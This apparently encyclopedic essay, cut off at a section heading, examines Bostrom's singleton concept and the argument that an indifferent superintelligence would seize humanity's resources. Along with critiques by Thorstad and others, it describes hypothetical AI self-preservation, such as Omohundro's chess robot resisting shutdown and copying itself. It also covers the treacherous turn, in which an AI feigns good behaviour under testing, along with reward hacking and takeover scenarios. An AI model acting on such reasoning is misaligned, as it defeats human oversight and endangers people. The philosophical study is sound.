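# Bostrom's singleton and the claim that a superintelligence would turn humanity's resources to its own goals

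## What a singleton is and what the claim about resources says

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which no rival can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s to compare possible futures for humanity, and later used it in an argument about artificial intelligence. He argues that if the first machine to outperform people at almost everything reached that top position, and its goals involved neither helping nor harming people, it would probably take the land, energy and raw matter people depend on, because these help with almost any goal.

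The concept of a singleton is much broader than the argument about resources. Bostrom first proposed it as a possible remedy for dangers that arise when nobody is in charge.

### The definition and its examples

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. In this short note, which appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006, he writes up informal remarks he had published in 2002. He gives the agency at the top two powers: the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

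A singleton is defined relative to a domain, so several could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if an independent space colony or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Formal rank does not make an organisation a singleton if others can still interfere with it. The United Nations has nearly every state as a member, but it is not a singleton because it cannot stop a powerful state from defying it.

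Bostrom's examples vary widely. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else was strong enough to endanger it or thwart its plans. Another example is the "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which goes on to dominate the world.

Two further examples stretch the idea a good deal. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, with no common ruler. In the other, a moral code spreads until it covers everyone. Bostrom suggests this could happen if the code tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can monitor who else does, staying outside becomes a disadvantage, and even people with no sympathy for the code have a selfish reason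 to join. He counts the result as a singleton if the universal code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

World government is therefore only one of many kinds of singleton. Bostrom's definition fits some of the others less well. A world united by shared values has no central body that makes decisions, and Bostrom does not explain how it would deal with its first dissenters, as it would have to in order to prevent threats. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, uses a looser test that fits these cases better, requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. The difficulty hardly matters for the argument about AI, since a dominant machine clearly counts as a singleton.

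Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it aims at. Even a superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could limit itself to guaranteeing security and carrying out a few other minimal tasks of government. He warns against picturing a giant, rigid, micromanaging bureaucracy, because only some possible singletons would be like that. *Singleton*, a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, describes the same internal freedom as freedom within strict limits. It adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate one on coming to power.

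### What a singleton could solve, and what it could not undo

Bostrom uses one word for such different arrangements because they can all solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back, but a party that held back alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

Bostrom used the term early on in *Existential Risks* (2002), which ends with an appendix about evolution among digital minds. Such minds could copy themselves almost instantly, given the resources, so selection among them could run far faster than it does among animals. Some, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that people value but that bring no competitive return. If property rights held nearly perfectly, the hobbyists would own a shrinking share of a growing whole. If property rights were weaker, they might die out. A society could protect them, say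 by taxing everyone else, but a neighbouring society that didn't would grow faster and eventually displace it. The only way to preserve what people value may be a singleton, with one independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

The later note covers this problem and three others. The first is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows and which future weapons could make fatal. The second is a race to colonise space, which could use up resources that everyone might have shared, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted from a model in 1998. The third is extreme inequality. Bostrom imagines a state, an elite group or an individual who gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to appropriate enormous amounts of resources. The winner might become a singleton. He suggests that a singleton people had set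 up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. In this version, humans take the resources, using AI as a tool.

The main argument against a singleton is that it could be a bad one. Bostrom lists ways other states limit the damage when one state goes bad: competitors overtake a country that ruins its own economy, foreign powers intervene, people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. None of this works under a bad singleton, since nothing independent is left outside it. A good singleton might guard against the danger by deliberately preserving different kinds of society within itself. Lesser drawbacks include extra layers of administration and the violence that could follow if one group tried to create a singleton by force in a multipolar world, where several powerful agents coexist and none can overrule the rest.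 Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could also have drawbacks and risks in some situations.

### The singleton hypothesis and Bostrom's later uses of the idea

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. He doesn't give a date or a numerical probability.

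Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a singleton. Human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and if that trend continues, it will end in a single order. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI could all make central control easier. One party might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and use it to stop others from catching up. Or people might come to want a singleton because they see coordination problems getting worse, perhaps after a catastrophe; the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But Bostrom also notes that cryptography could make a strongly centralised singleton harder to form, and that people might resist one because they judge the risks too high.

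Bostrom adds that a singleton, once it existed, might be perpetually stable. He says this only at the end of the note, but it is important support for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis has no deadline. If, for illustration, a singleton has a 5 per cent chance of forming in every century and none ever dissolves, the chance that none has formed after n centuries is 0.95 to the power n. That is about 60 per cent after ten centuries and about 8 per cent after fifty. Bostrom does not make this calculation, and it fails if the chance per century keeps falling, for instance because people spread out to places that no single agency can control. But it shows how someone could believe the hypothesis without expecting a singleton soon, or expecting a machine to be in charge of it. The historical trend is weaker support than it looks, because none of the international bodies furthest along it can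 prevent threats to its own supremacy, and most are not supreme at all.

Bostrom returned to the idea under other names in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for useful technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of at least half that lasts more than a decade. In the default condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something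 terrible, no mechanism reliably settles the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom argues that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing within states and effective governance above them. He writes here of global governance and a "unipolar world order", and cites the singleton note in passing, for other benefits that such governance might bring. This governance could be narrower than a singleton, because it has to settle only the disputes in which failure would mean devastation and can let states disagree about much else. He allows that, for the hypothesis, one superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody in an emergency. He also raises the old objection that a world government would be a single point of failure.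 If a pernicious ideology captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. Bostrom offers no overall verdict. His case is about human institutions, and AI comes in mainly as one of several technologies over which states might race.

In an August 2026 copy of his homepage, Bostrom writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". This is a view about timing and leaves open whether one system or many would end up with the power.

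### The terms of the argument about AI

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats grandmasters does not qualify, because it cannot negotiate a lease or plan a vaccine trial. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known statement of the argument, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and human fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way.

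A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The only adult in a room of toddlers has a similar advantage on a small scale, because she can decide every dispute over the toys even if she chooses not to. If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it to put itself beyond challenge, the result is a singleton.

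The argument also depends on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Somebody saving for a holiday wants the money to buy a ticket and the ticket to take the trip, but may want the trip for its own sake. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, Bostrom never defines final goals there, but a final goal is the one to which the agent tailors everything else it does. On this reading, his argument appeals to the possibility of a superintelligent AI whose final goals are stable over time and override all other considerations. Whether the systems people actually build would have such goals is a separate question.

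Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states two theses about how intelligence relates to goals. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. As a rough analogy, a satellite navigator finds the best route to a hospital or to a planned burglary equally well, and a better navigator is no more likely to pick the hospital. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely bad goals are. If it holds, we cannot assume that a sufficiently clever machine would come to care about people simply by being clever.

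The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving almost any final goal. For example, almost all students who want to become surgeons, film directors or monks want to stay alive and have somewhere to sleep. One proposed intermediate goal is resource acquisition, which means gaining matter, energy, space, computing capacity or money.

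Three more terms recur in the literature. An indifferent agent has final goals that give no weight to what happens to humans. It can harm them without hostility, just as a contractor can drain a marsh for a car park without having anything against the frogs there. An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value to it. Offered a choice between a certain 4 units of value and an even chance of 10 or nothing, it takes the gamble, because half of 10 is 5. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its own future, whether or not anybody dies.

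### The claim, step by step

The 2002 paper contains an early version of the claim, outside its appendix on singletons. Bostrom imagines that people build the first superintelligence and mistakenly make a subgoal its supreme goal. When they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question in the process. He explicitly assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to do this. In his rough ranking of sudden ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end, he places this scenario fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity might be living.

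The machine in this story would use people and their planet because they are made of matter it needs, not because it is hostile to anyone. More generally, the claim is that a superintelligence would turn humanity's resources to its own goals.

1. One AI becomes dominant. It gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it, so that no person, state or other machine can stop it.
2. Its final goals give humans no weight, for or against.
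3. Resources serve those goals. More matter, energy, space or computing capacity would help the AI to achieve them, including the resources that humans now use.
4. Nothing makes taking those resources too costly. Neither resistance, nor the loss of something that humans could offer in exchange, nor the sheer effort involved outweighs the gain.
5. Humans therefore lose what they live on, and with it control over their future and probably their lives.

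The concept of a singleton belongs to the first step and implies none of the later ones. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but it fails the second step because its citizens choose its goals. A friendly superintelligence could have the power to take every field on Earth and still let farmers keep them. Even a singleton machine that was indifferent to humans would not threaten the fields if its goals needed very little, or if taking the land would set those goals back more than having it would advance them.

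## Bostrom's argument that a dominant AI would take the resources humans need

Bostrom spent about a decade working out why an indifferent AI would take what humans need, and other writers supplied important parts of the argument. He gave the best-known example in 2003. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with much more modest goals would also be dangerous. That same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most quoted sentence on the subject. Bostrom made the argument most fully in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book.

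### The paperclip maximiser and the chess robot

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Such a machine is now called a paperclip maximiser.

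Bostrom picked paperclips, an arbitrary thing to want, to show that a machine's motives need not resemble human ones. He thought it equally possible to build a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity. He argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival, because it would probably develop weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and because the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. He also expected it to keep its original top goal, since an agent that wants one thing will not usually choose to become an agent that wants something else. This reasoning applies whether the machine starts out friendly or as a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom still favoured building superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology, and this approach seemed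 to minimise the overall risk.

The paperclip example doesn't show much about other goals. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has an obvious use for more metal, but it is less clear why a machine whose only goal is to play chess would need a planet's resources.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro thinks that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

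In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so it tries to prevent that. It breaks into other machines and copies itself onto them. It also seeks space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because more of these would help with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. A later paper from his website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to rob banks. It would also want to acquire resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from using them.

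All this assumes that the robot plans consistently. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could travel in circles for ever, using up time and energy without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such waste behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to move towards this ideal by removing their own inconsistencies wherever that doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom was later more cautious on a related point, noting that an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

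In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Omohundro had listed matter among the things an AI would want, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this includes people. He also imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system and would not need robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would kill people unless the AI took them into account when deciding how to do it.

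### Why almost any goal would call for more resources

Bostrom stated these ideas more carefully in 2012, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a human urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he remarks, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. He expects five instrumental goals to be widely shared: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

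Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to expect that a superintelligence with no society to impress might want only enough computers to run its own mind, perhaps with some virtual reality. He begins his discussion of resources with this objection, which draws on a comparison with humans. People often gather far more than they need, and much of the reason is social, since wealth brings status, friends and mates.

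Bostrom first points out that the value of a resource depends on what its owner can do with it. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use to a medieval farmer. An AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, which would make them useful for almost any goal. It could use them to run its own mind faster and for longer, create physical or simulated living beings, or build backup systems and defences in case something went wrong. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

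Bostrom then argues that getting more resources would come to take the AI very little effort. It would need to build only one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. If, for illustration, every probe built one copy per century, there would be about a thousand after ten centuries and about a million after twenty. The speed of light would eventually slow this growth, but the AI would still have to build only the first probe itself. Even slightly useful resources would then be worth collecting.

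*Superintelligence 8*, a commentary on the chapter about cognitive superpowers in Bostrom's 2014 book, gives his estimate that the matter and energy a dominant AI could collect would support at least about 10^85 computational operations, enough to emulate 10^58 human lives.

In the last step of his argument, Bostrom considers an AI whose goals concern only one small place, such as its home planet. It would still have a use for distant resources, because it could build computers from them to work out how best to arrange the planet, and could surround the planet with ever stronger defences. Each improvement might help less than the one before, but if further resources also keep getting easier to acquire, the AI might go on acquiring them indefinitely.

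A footnote considers an AI that cares less about the future than about the present. Suppose a probe costs C to launch at time t and brings in resources worth B after a journey of d years. If the AI discounts the future at a rate r, the launch is worth this much to it now:

e^(−rt) × (B × e^(−rd) − C)

The launch date appears only in the first factor, which is always positive. If a launch would be worthwhile today, the same launch would be worthwhile in 100 million years, so discounting alone never ends the expansion. But the length of the journey matters, because at 5 per cent a year, a 100-year journey multiplies the value of the resources by about 0.007, and they would have to be worth nearly 150 times the cost of the launch. Bostrom mentions this discount only as a constant factor, but it means that a very impatient AI might never go into space. That would not help humans much, because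 such an AI would have most reason to use the resources closest to it.

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent singleton would want unlimited resources under an extremely wide range of possible final goals. He pictures its infrastructure spreading outwards in a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach. Almost all of this reasoning is about space, and Bostrom doesn't discuss what happens to humans until the end of the paper.

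### The AI that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that an AI could keep using resources even if its goal were one it could finish. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check that there are exactly 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then to check again. If extra checks have no downside for the AI and it has no other use for the resources, it will never stop.

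This is easier to see with some invented numbers. Say that the outcome is worth 1 to the AI if it has 32 good paperclips and 0 if it does not. It starts with a 1 per cent doubt about its count, each check halves the doubt, and it can correct any mistake it finds. The gain from the nth check is the doubt before the check minus the doubt after it:

0.01 × 2^−(n−1) − 0.01 × 2^−n = 0.01 × 2^−n

The first check gains 0.005, the second 0.0025, and each later check half as much as the one before, so the gain never reaches zero. An expected-utility maximiser takes any gain that exceeds what it gives up to get it. If checking uses nothing it values, it keeps checking forever, even though all the checks together gain only 0.01.

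Now suppose the AI loses 0.00001 by making each check. The ninth check gains about 0.0000195, so it is worth making. The tenth gains about 0.0000098, which is less than the loss, so the AI stops after nine. Even if the loss were a million times smaller, the AI would stop after 29.

If each check has a fixed cost above zero, the AI eventually stops checking. It goes on for ever only if the cost falls at least as fast as the gain. For instance, if the first check costs 0.004 and each later check costs half as much as the one before, every check is worth making. Bostrom's argument about space relies on this kind of decline, because he expects the cost of acquiring further resources to keep falling. If that cost levelled off, even at a very low figure, an AI whose gains kept shrinking towards zero would eventually stop acquiring resources.

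An AI built to make 32 paperclips would avoid using up electricity or flattening a town only if doing so made 32 good paperclips less likely, or if its designers had made it care about those effects. For example, a new machine might carry a small risk of an accident that damages the paperclips, or people might attack the AI if it takes too much. If no such risk remains, even a very modest goal can have harmful consequences for everyone else.

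But the AI could keep checking forever without using more and more resources, for example by keeping a single camera pointed at the paperclips. To conclude that the AI would never stop acquiring resources, Bostrom also has to assume that more equipment would make it at least slightly more certain than the camera does, and that the extra certainty would be worth the resources the equipment would require.

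### Bostrom's own qualifications

Bostrom does not think every intelligent agent would want unlimited resources. An AI without easy ways to reach new resources, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. The same may be true of an AI that has to compete with equally powerful rivals. If they have already taken everything within reach, it may have nothing left to colonise.

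Bostrom is less certain about an AI that sees no rivals but cannot be sure that none exist. Its reasons would depend on strategic considerations that he says we don't fully understand, and he allows that these may be important qualifications to his argument. The AI might suspect, for instance, that it is living in a computer simulation created by another superintelligence. Its best course would then depend on what kind of simulation it thinks this is. Bostrom gives no example of how this might change its behavior, but such an AI might leave people alone in case somebody was testing it.

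Even a secure singleton might decide not to develop a technology because it foresees no use for it, or because the development would take too many resources for a distant benefit. Its final goals or a binding promise might rule out certain kinds of research. It might also worry about its own stability. A world government, for example, might not want weapons that would be easy to make and disastrous if the government fell apart. A singleton might have a similar worry about von Neumann probes, which would copy themselves many light years away, where it could not easily correct them. Bostrom does not apply this worry to the probes, but his argument that expansion would take few resources relies on them.

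Not every AI would try to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions, as a rare exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. An AI also has to know enough about itself to see why more resources would help. The LessWrong entry *Instrumental convergence* explains that an AI will not automatically look for more computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more hardware. A chess program with no model of itself, for example, will not look for more computing power even when it is losing badly.

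### Three ways humans could lose

An AI that wanted more resources might harm humans because it could use their bodies or what they live on, or because they might get in its way. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013) mentions all three reasons in a passage about a machine that wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Some of these reasons are much more plausible than others.

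Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is about human bodies, which contain very little matter. Eight billion people weighing 60 kilograms each have a total mass of about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI that wanted carbon or iron could get nearly all of it without harming anyone. People would die this way only if the AI was using practically everything.

Humans could be harmed much sooner by losing the land and energy they depend on. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes a scenario in which superintelligent AIs harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy for other purposes served the AIs' goals better than supporting human life, humans would be unlikely to survive. For example, if solar panels covered the world's farmland, people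 would starve even if the AIs never meant to kill them.

The third danger is that the AI might see humans as a threat. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that it would correctly see that people don't want it to take their resources, and would therefore try to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason in "Instrumental Convergence", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might compete with the first for everything within reach. The first AI would therefore want to stop them soon, before it has everything else in place. Yudkowsky and Soares think this pressure might even push a young AI into acting too early.

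This last reason is strongest while the AI is still vulnerable. A singleton, by definition, can prevent any threat to its position, so people endanger it less, and it may be able to control them without killing them. The argument that a secure AI would harm humans therefore has to depend mainly on what it could gain by using resources they need.

None of these dangers requires the AI to hate anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss as science fiction the idea that robots would rebel because they had come to resent their low status, as a primate might. Hatred would be a rather specific goal, because the AI would have to care about people to want them to suffer. Indifference could arise simply because its designers failed to make it care. In claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, Yudkowsky describes leaving people alive as an opportunity cost, because the AI gives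 up whatever else it could have done with their atoms.

An AI that is indifferent to people also differs from one that has a badly specified goal about them. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Brundage (2015) repeats an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which people tell an AI to keep everybody safe and happy and it entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. This AI would keep humans alive because its goal is about them. An indifferent AI would have no reason to keep them alive unless they were useful to it or too much trouble to remove.

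### The argument in *Superintelligence*

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combines these ideas with the claim that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and concludes that the result could easily be human extinction. Brundage observes that the possibility of combining intelligence with strange goals matters mainly when very different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour.

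Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, diagrams the argument. He takes its conclusion to be that existential catastrophe, here the extinction of human civilisation, is a plausible default outcome of a rapid rise to superintelligence. Three premises directly support this conclusion. They are that a superintelligence could control every resource on Earth, that its intelligence would not determine its goals, and that it would probably seek as many physical resources as it could. Betz applies the last premise to all superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, whereas Bostrom made the weaker claim in 2012 that "many intelligent agents" were likely to pursue such instrumental goals. Bostrom's wording leaves open whether the first superintelligence would be one of those agents.

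In the 2012 paper, Bostrom allows that an indifferent AI might not be dangerous if people arranged things so that promoting human welfare was the best way for it to reach its goals. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might work peacefully with people for as long as they supply it with computers. But its cooperation would depend on those circumstances, and it would stop at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from cooperating.

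In the book Bostrom calls this danger the treacherous turn. He is answering people who think careful testing would reveal a dangerous AI before its release. A friendly AI behaves well under test, but so does an unfriendly one that understands its situation, because its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down. The makers therefore cannot tell from the test which kind they have. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made the same point in 2010, warning that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful. Bostrom's reply works only for an AI that can recognise a test and plan beyond it. A less capable system with the same goals might give itself away while people could still do something about it.

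## Philosophical objections: from useful resources to catastrophic pursuit

Philosophers who criticise Bostrom's argument mostly accept that resources are useful. They doubt that we can infer from this what an AI would do, or that an AI would take enough resources to ruin humanity. They usually claim only that nobody has shown a dominant AI to be dangerous. Few make the stronger claim, which is harder to defend, that it would be safe.

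### Why the usefulness of money doesn't make people rob banks

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some things, such as resources, would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
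3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad calls these three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Bostrom's 2012 definition moves from usefulness to pursuit with the single word "implying", and several later writers state only that certain things are useful. He thinks the argument for existential risk needs catastrophic pursuit, which is a far stronger claim.

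Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Nearly everyone pursues money to some degree, far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people don't want to rule the world, and not just because they expect to fail.

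The example shows that an agent may refuse to do some things to get a resource it would find useful, but not that an AI would hold back. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he cares about other people, and an indifferent agent, by definition, doesn't care about them. If it could get away with the robbery and nothing it valued was at stake, it would take the money. So his objection does little to weaken the argument once we assume that the AI is indifferent, and mainly gives us a reason to ask why we should assume that.

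In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI with many goals, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Their AI cares about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things, and keeping today's humans happy, alive and free is not the best way to get any of them. Some of its preferences are open-ended, so it could always use more resources to satisfy them.

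Suppose an AI has 100 independent goals and each has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. But if each goal also had a 5 per cent chance of protecting people, the AI would be just as likely to have at least one protective goal. The outcome would depend on how common the protective goals were and how much weight the AI gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce a huge variety of goals that researchers can't predict or shape well. Thorstad doubts that an AI's goals would resemble a random draw, because people choose its training and it can learn values from them.

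Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people. They predict disaster from superintelligences that don't care at all, so both sides could agree about the bank and still disagree about what kind of AI people will build.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad takes his main target from Joseph Carlsmith, who set out the danger in a 2021 report and again in 2025. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith predicts that by 2070:

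1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful enough to matter and that make and carry out plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind, whose goals are what people want them to be, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
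5. The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it. If each had, say, an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. An objection that cut the chance of power-seeking from 80 to 20 per cent would reduce the total to about 7 per cent. That would seriously weaken the argument, but many people would still find a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe alarming.

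Critics have disputed several premises on the list. Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that disempowerment could fall well short of a catastrophe. Thorstad focuses on the premises about alignment and power-seeking, because both rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Carlsmith's reason for expecting power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so an AI that misbehaves because of its objectives will generally have an incentive, "other things equal", to gain power and keep it. Other things are not equal for Thorstad at the bank, because his other values restrain him. But Carlsmith is discussing an AI whose objectives have already gone wrong, and we can't count on its remaining values to restrain it in the same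 way.

He also predicts only that some misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would. One such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it could overpower everyone else. In Bostrom's version, the goals of whichever AI becomes dominant matter most, and these could be unusual.

### How badly misaligned would an AI have to be?

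Thorstad mainly criticizes what he calls the argument from misalignment. The argument assumes that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that such agents would probably pursue some things to the point of disempowering humanity. He replies that "misaligned" covers both trivial and terrible faults. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't lead it to take anyone's property.

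He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI sees human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the AI may see disempowerment as very bad, but it stands to gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs the harm. For example, an AI might value each paperclip at 1 and count disempowering humanity as a loss of a trillion. It would not disempower humanity to gain a billion paperclips. But the Earth has the mass of about 6 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips, and a gain of that size would far outweigh the loss.

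Defenders give several reasons to expect serious misalignment. One is that designers often reward an AI for something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also generalise badly to new situations. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they later gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In an essay that Thorstad discusses, Richard Ngo and Bales add that faulty goals may be hard to detect, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and an AI with such goals may have an incentive to deceive us.

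Thorstad accepts that some of this will happen but doubts that it will scale up to catastrophe. The agents in these experiments were very simple, and he expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes. He also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to take them so literally. To illustrate this, he tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, because its aim would be to save lives and avoid needless harm. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening chests.

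These answers are good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean. They count against the idea that a superintelligence would give everyone cancer because it misunderstood its instructions. Newer models would probably answer much as GPT-4o did, since training on human writing helps teach a model what people mean. But Bostrom's indifferent AI could understand its instructions perfectly well and still have no reason to care about the people who gave them.

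The answers are much weaker evidence of how an AI would act. Thorstad described the atrocity and asked for an opinion of it, whereas an AI working on a real task would have to notice the harm and reject the plan unprompted. Developers now build language models into agents that make and carry out plans, and saying the right thing about a plan is a different skill from choosing a good one. A system that wanted to disempower humanity would have given Thorstad the same answers, since, as he himself observes, it would hardly announce its aim.

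What a developer rewards in training can also affect a language model's behaviour, whatever the model has learned about morality. A later version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites work from 2023 in which language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This result doesn't show that the models would try to disempower anyone outside the game.

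In most of his paper, Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic pursuit. In a passage about formal theorems he goes further and says that a superintelligence with imperfect training could reliably work out that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. If it acted on that conclusion, Bostrom's prediction would be false as well as unproven. But this again requires the superintelligence to do what it knows is right, and GPT-4o's answers cannot show that it would.

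### Whether a clever enough AI would question its goals

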